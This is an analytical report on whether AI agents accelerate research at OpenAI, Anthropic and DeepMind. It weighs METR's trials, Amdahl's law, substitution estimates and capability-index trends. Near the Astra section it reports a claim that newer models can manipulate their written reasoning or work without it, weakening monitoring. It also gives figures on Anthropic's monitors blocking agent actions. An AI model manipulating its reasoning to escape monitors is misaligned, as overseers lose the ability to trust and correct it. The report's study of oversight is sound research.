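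Interviewees could also reasonably use "helped generate" to describe different kinds of contribution. Codex might propose a new way to mix training data, and a researcher might test it and find that it works. Or Codex might compare 50 existing mixtures at a researcher's request, and the researcher might notice a pattern in the results and work out the reason. In the second case, the researcher had the insight but would not have had it without the agent's work.

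One researcher had "no confidence" that they would continue to have better ideas than AI. This is only one person's forecast, but a researcher who works with the agents every day is better placed than most to make it. The forecast is consistent with the complaints about agents' judgment, since an agent can have poor judgment now and still be improving quickly.

### Feeling faster and being faster

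In September, OpenAI cited its staff's impression that agents are accelerating research, but that impression is not independent of the company's measurements. The same activity that raises the measurements, such as agents running overnight and producing large amounts of code, may also make researchers feel that research is moving faster. If much of that activity is wasted, both the impression and the measurements could be misleading.

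*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized controlled trial in which METR tested programmers' impressions of this kind with 16 open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and split large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

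The trial covered 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had moderate experience with AI, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed AI had reduced it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. At these rates, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80, an underestimate of about a third.

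Random assignment makes this result convincing. If the developers had decided when to use AI, they might have used it on the hardest tasks, which would have made AI look slow. But the result applies only to experts working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now old, so it is weak evidence on whether today's agents speed up OpenAI's researchers. The error in the developers' own estimates is more relevant because it persisted even after they had finished the work.

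People may make this mistake because typing less feels easier, and it is natural to confuse less effort with less time. They may also remember the time an agent solved a problem in two minutes better than the many small corrections they made to its other work. Better agents will not necessarily fix either problem. A researcher who starts five agents and moves between them may find it even harder to say how long any one task took.

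### METR's second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table shows them beside the results of the first trial. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI.

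| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18 percent reduction in time means about 22 percent more work done per hour (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22). Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data do not rule out that AI made no difference. But METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this mostly on conversations with participants, and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

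The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a reduction of 47 percent. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial finds no effect.

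Other problems could push the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

Measuring time was also difficult, because developers often did something else while an agent worked. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, while counting only the minutes spent writing instructions, and forgetting the time spent checking, would make it look faster. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, and a measure of time alone cannot account for that.

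METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound on the real benefit for these developers. The follow-up study did take place, contrary to VibecodedThis' *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, but the developers with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from it.

The first trial is a reason to suspect that researchers in OpenAI's survey overestimate how much agents help them. The second shows that an experiment can underestimate the benefit when people avoid working without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that they find AI valuable. One developer compared going back to the old way of working to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But the reluctance could also come from comfort or habit, and people may prefer to use AI even when it slows them down.

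### Speed and value

METR has since tried to improve its questions. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer their work would have taken without it. The answers can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project.

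Suppose the researcher spends four and a half days of a five-day week on ordinary work and half a day on a dashboard that would have taken five days without AI. All of this work would have taken nine and a half days without AI, so the speed-up is 1.9-fold. But if the dashboard is worth no more than half a day of ordinary work, the researcher has created no extra value that week.

OpenAI's question about headcount comes closer to measuring value, because a sensible respondent would not give up four colleagues for low-value output such as extra dashboards. The question is therefore better suited to judging whether agents are worth having. The answers are still self-reports, though, and respondents may overestimate value for the same reasons that they overestimate speed.

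Workers in METR's survey reported that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to a chart reproduced by VibecodedThis. The simplest reading of OpenAI's survey gives 1.67 times, which falls within that range. The agreement is weak support for either figure, since both groups could be making the same mistake. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. Dividing METR's survey range by 1.5 to correct for an error of that size would reduce it to roughly 1.1 to 1.4. This correction is only an illustration, because it comes from 16 people using older tools and concerns speed rather than value.

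OpenAI could measure the error in its own staff's estimates of time saved by giving a few dozen researchers the same set of tasks, randomly deciding who may use agents for each, and asking those who used them how much time they saved. Comparing their answers with the measured difference in completion time would show how far to trust the rest of the survey. METR is considering similar experiments with fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back the tasks that AI does best. However, a task simple enough to give to 30 people may not be much like research.

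METR also proposes randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would capture benefits that spread across tasks, such as running several agents at once, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part. An employer might have less trouble with refusals than an outside group that pays volunteers by the hour. But it would have to take agents away from some of its researchers for weeks, which, if the survey is right, they would find about as bad as losing 40 percent of their colleagues.

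## Why more activity need not mean equally faster progress

Agents can save researchers many hours on individual tasks but bring the next model only a little sooner, because people still have to do the rest of the work and wait for chips. OpenAI itself argued in September that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and limit further progress. It called computing power "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

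A simple formula shows how tight such a limit can be. The formula probably overstates the limit, because it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work even when part of it comes to take little effort. It is much less clear whether extra labor can also make up for scarce computing power, and the main published estimates are at opposite extremes.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers meet the same problem when they speed up one part of a computer program. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

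S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the accelerated part's share of the original time, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the job originally took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s.

If agents make 60 percent of the work in a 100-day research project ten times faster, that work takes 6 days instead of 60. The other 40 days of work are not accelerated, so the whole project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times faster. The unaccelerated work rises from 40 percent of the project's time to 87 percent. OpenAI described this shift, which economists call the Baumol effect.

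Infinitely fast agents would still leave those 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5. At this point, widening the range of tasks that agents can do helps more than making them faster. Doubling their speed from ten times to 20 times raises S from 2.2 to 2.3, while extending them from 60 to 70 percent of the work at the original speed raises it to 2.7. The spread of agents into monitoring and technical help may therefore matter more for the pace of research than even faster coding.

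The law also shows how a very large gain in one activity can produce only a modest gain overall. If Anthropic's staff had spent 30 percent of their time writing code, and the eightfold increase in merged lines meant that they wrote code eight times faster, their work as a whole would go only about 36 percent faster. In the blog post *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O’Shei (2026) contrasted informal reports by Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain in productivity with a doubling in the measured pace of capability progress. Both could be right, because a twelvefold gain on 55 percent of the work doubles the speed of the whole, although growth in computing power may also have contributed to the doubling.

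Amdahl's law can also overestimate the speedup. It is calculated as if tasks were done one after another, so time saved on any of them brings the end date forward. In a lab, many tasks overlap. If a training run takes three weeks and a colleague needs two of those weeks to write the evaluation, an agent that writes it in a day saves the colleague a lot of work, but the team still waits three weeks for the result.

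Agents can also create work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expected people to spend more of their time checking that agents have designed and run experiments correctly. In the 100-day project, ten extra days of checking would raise the total from 46 days to 56 and cut the speed-up from 2.2 to 1.8. Chan and colleagues recommended that AI companies track how researchers divide their time, which would show how much of it they spend checking. They thought at least some acceleration was plausible despite such frictions and limited computing power.

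### When cheap labor changes the work

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, but researchers who can hand work to agents have good reason to change the project. A team might have tested each idea on only one dataset because preparing a dataset took a week. If agents can prepare ten in a day, the team may test every idea on all ten. The project might take as long as before, so there would be no speedup as Amdahl's law measures it, but the team would be much less likely to pursue an idea that worked by luck.

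How much extra activity speeds up progress depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra datasets are useless without more of every other task. At higher values, researchers can get further by doing more of the tasks that have become easier.

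Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled AI research as a large set of tasks with σ between 0 and 1, so that each task can partly make up for others but none becomes dispensable. Combining tasks in this way turns Amdahl's law into a more general formula:

S = [(1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ = 0, this reduces to Amdahl's law. The table shows the results for the same example, in which agents accelerate 60 percent of the work, at Tadepalli's central value for σ (0.61) and at the ends of the range (0 and 0.83).

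| σ between tasks | Speed-up if agents are ten times faster | Upper limit with infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.61 | 3.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.83 | 3.6 | about 220 |

σ makes a moderate difference in the middle column and a very large one in the last column. Two people could agree almost exactly about what agents contribute to research today and still disagree widely about what far better agents would contribute, even if humans kept the same 40 percent of the tasks.

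Nobody has measured this elasticity inside an AI lab. Tadepalli took the value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy. Models of this kind use estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the whole economy, and the elasticity for AI research could be quite different.

Tadepalli used the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. For that to happen, agents have to take over new tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. The same chips also have to do more and more research work as the software improves, or there will be too few automated researchers for the tasks agents have taken over. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges. Tadepalli warned against reading this figure as the probability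 of such an acceleration.

The efficiency of AI labor improved too slowly in about 44 percent of the simulations, whereas agents took over people's remaining tasks too slowly in only about 15 percent. If the simulations are right, the human bottleneck that OpenAI described may loosen fairly quickly.

But this result depends on a doubtful assumption about which tasks are hard. Tadepalli ranked research tasks by how long they take a person and assumed that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. But some of the most important research tasks are short. Deciding which of two projects to drop might take an hour's meeting, and OpenAI's interviewees criticized agents' judgment on this kind of question. If such tasks remain hard to automate even as agents become able to complete longer ones, people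 will remain a bottleneck for longer than Tadepalli's model implies.

Tadepalli's model also includes only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, and leaves out the computing power their experiments need.

### Whether labor can replace computing power

Experiments use most of a lab's research chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models, and the rest to experiments. O’Shei argued that agents cut the time it takes to write scripts and find bugs from days to hours, but that researchers still need cluster time, power and clean data to test an idea. Preparing experiments faster therefore mostly leaves more of them waiting for chips.

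A lab limited by computing power could still progress faster by choosing its experiments better. If one in ten ideas works and the lab has enough chips for ten large tests a month, it finds one improvement a month. If agents screen the ideas first, so that one in five of those tested works, the lab finds two with the same chips, as many as it would find by doubling its computing power without the screening.

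Some evidence suggests that AI can help screen research ideas. Chan and colleagues described an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Agents could also design smaller tests that give the same information, or stop failing runs sooner. Skeptics reply that small tests can mislead, so researchers eventually have to try an idea at close to full scale, which is expensive however carefully they plan it.

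Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on four AI labs, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily use one in place of the other should have responded by using a lot more computing power per person. A lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio the same. Their first equation is:

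ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The elasticity σ here is between labor and computing power, rather than between tasks. It measures how the ratio of research computing power to staff (K/H) responds to the ratio of staff pay to the price of computing power (w/r). Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that if pay rises 10 percent relative to the price of computing power, a lab uses about 28 percent more computing power per person. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labor could keep raising research effort even with a fixed number of chips.

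Their second model accounts for AI models getting larger. Experiments at close to full scale need far more computing power than they did a few years ago, so a lab with ten times as many chips may not be able to run any more of them. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of computing power with the number of such experiments it could support. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers brings no progress without more large experiments.

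The table shows how much research effort would grow if a lab had much more labor but no more computing power (or, in the second model, no more large experiments). It simplifies by giving the two inputs equal weight, and it includes a middle value of 0.5 for comparison.

| σ between labor and the fixed input | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
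| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

The data are too poor to distinguish between these cases. They consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the labs, so they set it at a third of training computing for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be badly off.

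This assumption is a bigger problem for the second model, because a constant fraction means that every lab could always run the same number of large experiments. The second model also has training computing on both sides of its equation, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. The first model has better data but does not account for the growing amount of computing that large experiments need, which is the reason to worry about a bottleneck. Both models also assume that only people did research during those years. Agents might be better or worse than people at finding ways to save computing power.

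Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They suggested that labs randomly vary how much labor and computing power for experiments each team gets, then compare the results. That would be expensive, so they proposed using agents for the additional labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If a manager expected 10 percent more progress from doubling the researchers, 20 percent from doubling the computing power and 90 percent from doubling both, each input would clearly be limiting the gains from the other.

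Agents add to the competition for chips by running on chips themselves. Cunningham and colleagues quoted an OpenAI announcement from July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share must have been 1 percent or less, because the final share cannot exceed 100 percent. If it started at 0.1 percent, agents were using 10 percent of research computing by July, which would displace a noticeable number of experiments unless total research computing grew to make room. Cunningham and colleagues thought the share was probably still small.

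They also made a rough estimate of whether better models speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. The strength of this feedback is a product of three links, so one weak link can hold back the loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first link at about 1, because both research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The product of the three links is therefore about 0.6, below the required 1, though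 they believe the gain has been rising.

The 9 percent could well be too high. It comes from self-reports, and METR's first trial showed how wrong those can be. It also refers to engineers' productivity, and Amdahl's law gives good reason to expect a smaller gain in the pace of research as a whole.

Even if the product rose above 1, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Suppose a model's computation comes in two equal parts and agents cut one of them to a tenth. Total computation then falls only by a factor of about 1.8, and further work on the improved part can save little more. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most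 twice as efficient.

### Where Astra's computing power went

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July security incident and began restricting Astra on 7 August. These events provide a little direct evidence of how its research responds to sudden shortages.

The July and August measures affected total computing differently. OpenAI reported that computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply after the July shutdown, while teams adapted to the new rules. Some of the chips previously used for reinforcement learning may have gone to other work, which the figures do not cover. The August restrictions applied only to Astra, and researchers could continue working with other models.

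OpenAI's text gives no totals for the shift in GPUs, the chips used for training, in the week after 7 August. But its three percentages (a 59.2 percent fall for Astra-class models, a 17.2 percent rise for others and an offset of about 85 percent) are enough to work out how large Astra's share was. If a is that share before the change, then:

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

The solution is a ≈ 0.25, so Astra had about a quarter of the GPUs. Out of every 100 GPUs in use before the change, the allocation moved like this:

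| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

A restriction that took away well over half of Astra's GPUs therefore reduced the total by only about 2 percent. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI quickly moves chips to other uses, and that restricting one model slows a lab's overall activity by a much smaller proportion. It also suggests that computing power was scarce, because researchers who already had all the chips they wanted for other models would have had little use for Astra's.

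Some of that week's increase in work on other models might have happened anyway, because teams were still recovering from the July restrictions. OpenAI said only that the pattern was consistent with researchers switching models, and cited anecdotal reports that they had found other uses for the chips. One week is also too short to show whether they kept finding good uses.

Astra's share was probably not normally a quarter, either. OpenAI described the August fall as a further drop, after the July measures had already reduced the level. Most of the work remaining after those measures had been safety and security testing, so some of what OpenAI lost in August may not have been aimed at making Astra more capable.

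GPU allocation does not measure the value of the work, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. Researchers had presumably used those chips for Astra because they expected to learn more that way. If an hour of GPU time on other models was worth half as much as an hour on Astra, the switch made up for a little over 40 percent of the loss, rather than 85 percent. Switching models could sacrifice almost no value for an idea that works the same way in every model, but it would sacrifice much more for questions that only the most capable model can answer.

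The August figures also don't help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The figures show researchers moving chips from one model to another. To show that labor can replace computing power, OpenAI would need evidence that researchers got equally good results from fewer chips.

The two-week pause was a different kind of bottleneck, because more researchers or chips would not necessarily have ended it sooner. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, predicted in an essay published on the same day as the September report that AI progress would increasingly be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work. Pachocki says that this is becoming less reliable, and that the newest models can manipulate what they write or complete some complex tasks without writing any reasoning.

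This kind of delay lengthens a project proportionally more when agents speed up the rest of the work. A two-week pause adds 10 percent to a 20-week project, but 25 percent if agents cut the project to eight weeks.

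## Capability trends and assessments of other laboratories

If agents speed up research despite these bottlenecks, OpenAI's models should eventually improve faster. Public test scores make it unlikely that their pace of improvement had doubled by the fall of 2026, but a moderate increase would not be visible in those scores. The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, where METR found that models had been improving about twice as fast as before and thought AI was the main reason. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Because the labs measured different things, these results do not show which lab has automated the most research.

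### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. At first every model scores close to zero, and later the best ones all score close to 100 percent, so the benchmark no longer separates a good model from a better one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

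expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If a is 0.2, a model whose capability is ten points above the difficulty should score about 88 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

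Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These choices are arbitrary, so a point has no meaning of its own. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and going from 150 to 160 may take more or less research than going from 130 to 140.

A single overall score also hides differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis for Epoch AI, put Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. The software score probably matters more for research acceleration, since much of what agents do for researchers is programming.

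### OpenAI's models since 2024

The November report gives OpenAI's own version of the index. A lab's version can include unreleased models, but outsiders can roughly check it against Epoch AI's public scores.

| OpenAI model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 162 |
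| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 166 |

Astra scored 14 points more than GPT-5.2. If Astra came out nine to eleven months later, the score of OpenAI's best public model was rising by 15 to 19 points a year. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI was therefore at or slightly above the existing trend. If its pace had been double the trend, or 28 points a year, Astra should have scored between 173 and 178.

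This calculation is rough. The 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, so the true gain could have been from 9 to 17 points, before allowing for the uncertainty in Astra's score. Epoch AI's estimates also change a little as it adds data. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scores 147.1 in one Epoch dataset and 146.8 in another.

The choice of baseline matters even more. OpenAI gained only about 10 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, so the later gain of 15 to 19 points is a considerable acceleration by comparison. Starting the baseline three months earlier, with o1-mini, adds a 6-point jump and makes the later gains look more ordinary. The same scores can therefore support either no change in pace or a 50% increase, depending on the baseline.

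Astra is also an early test of how much agents help to improve models, because most of the year's agent use came too late to affect it much. If agents matter as much as OpenAI's researchers believe, their effect should be clearer in later models, although growth in computing power could also raise those models' scores.

Agents could be contributing to research even if the trend stays steady. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a lab would then need more research effort each year to gain the same number of points.

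### An acceleration before agents

AI progress has sped up before without much help from coding agents. Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

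Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, to the history of four capability measures. It compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, because a flexible curve can always match the data it was fitted to but will predict badly if it has only matched noise. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

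The agents of 2024 were too weak to be a plausible cause of the faster progress. A new training method can therefore roughly double the measured pace of progress, so a faster pace alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

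METR based its main estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval covers only statistical uncertainty within one analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relayed that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

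Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Such tasks are the easiest to train on and to grade automatically, so research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate for all developers gives a multiplier of about 1.3.

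The Rundown AI pointed out that the assessment was not a controlled experiment. METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that had gone without agents for a year, so it judged the cause of the speed-up from interviews, internal data and the weakness of other explanations. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and concluded that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although some researchers described "signs of life".

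Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors move faster. This reason is legitimate, but it could apply to almost any good evidence about research speed. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

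METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer with access to private data can thus reach and report a less comfortable conclusion than the company did.

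### Other explanations for Anthropic's trend

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates back to 2024, makes the best argument against attributing the trend to coding agents. In the public ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the industry as a whole did not reach four times its original pace.

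If reasoning models explain OpenAI's doubling, the same kind of large-scale training, about a year later, could explain Anthropic's. This is more plausible because OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily in 2026 without a second doubling in its public models.

METR partly allows for this, because it thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80 percent estimate is for October 2026. Anthropic might have sped up first through better training methods and then kept up the pace with help from agents. The argument is very strong against anyone who infers the cause from the slope alone, but weaker against METR, which also had interviews and internal data. Outsiders cannot check how strong that evidence is.

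Anthropic's scores may instead have jumped once and then risen somewhat faster than before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If a lab that normally gains 15 points a year got another 8 from a single move to a bigger model, a straight line through that year would show a pace of 23 points, about one and a half times normal, even though the lab's everyday research had not sped up. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence counts against a jump being the whole explanation.

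If Anthropic was catching up with a training method, its slope should settle at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If agents are the cause, the slope should keep getting steeper as they improve, and other labs that use them heavily should speed up too. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, particularly with only a handful of models.

### From eight times the code to faster research

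Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's count of merged code to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he considered.

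This need not conflict with Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed amount of work, because Anthropic's researchers wrote eight times as much code. Under the law, writing code eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only 36 percent if coding took 30 percent of the time. But if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code doubles the output even when nothing else changes.

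The assumption about quality is the weak point. If half of the new lines were padding, the useful amount would have grown fourfold, and the same cube root would give a gain of 1.6 times. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his modeling and that only Claude had checked the mathematics. His estimate also concerns researchers' output, which can double without doubling the pace of progress if experiments have to wait for chips. His estimate is compatible with METR's later one but does not confirm it.

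### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* directly estimated how much of the company's research and development AI already performs. It used Epoch AI's six-level automation scale, which OpenAI had not adopted when it borrowed the categories of work from the same source. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading corresponds to level 4, one below full automation. The Rundown AI gave the example of Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair, and asking an engineer whether to deploy it.

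IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) described how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much they involved AI, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work reached full autonomy.

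The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may overstate how suddenly daily work changed. If agents did most of a task in February but still needed close direction, the task did not count. A modest improvement could then push many similar tasks past the threshold within months. The index could also have missed a large improvement that left tasks just below the threshold.

Another problem is that Claude judges Claude's contribution, so a systematic error in its judgments would affect every task. The result is not necessarily wrong, but the evaluator, like OpenAI's classifier, needs checking against people's own ratings.

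The 26 percent figure alone also gives little information about speed, because most of the difference in speed depends on the work that Claude does not lead. Take 100 hours of work, of which Claude leads 26, collaborates on 64 and hardly affects 10. Suppose people need a tenth of the usual time for the work it leads. If collaboration halves the time for the 64 hours, the job takes about 45 hours of human time, a 2.2-fold gain. If collaboration saves only a tenth, the job takes about 70 hours, a 1.4-fold gain.

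Anthropic also published figures on oversight, which OpenAI's September report described mostly without numbers. According to IT之家, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. A real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions that month. A second system checked finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to human reviewers. People therefore now review only a small share of the agents' work, and the figures don't measure how many bad actions both systems missed.

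### Google DeepMind and the length of real tasks

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

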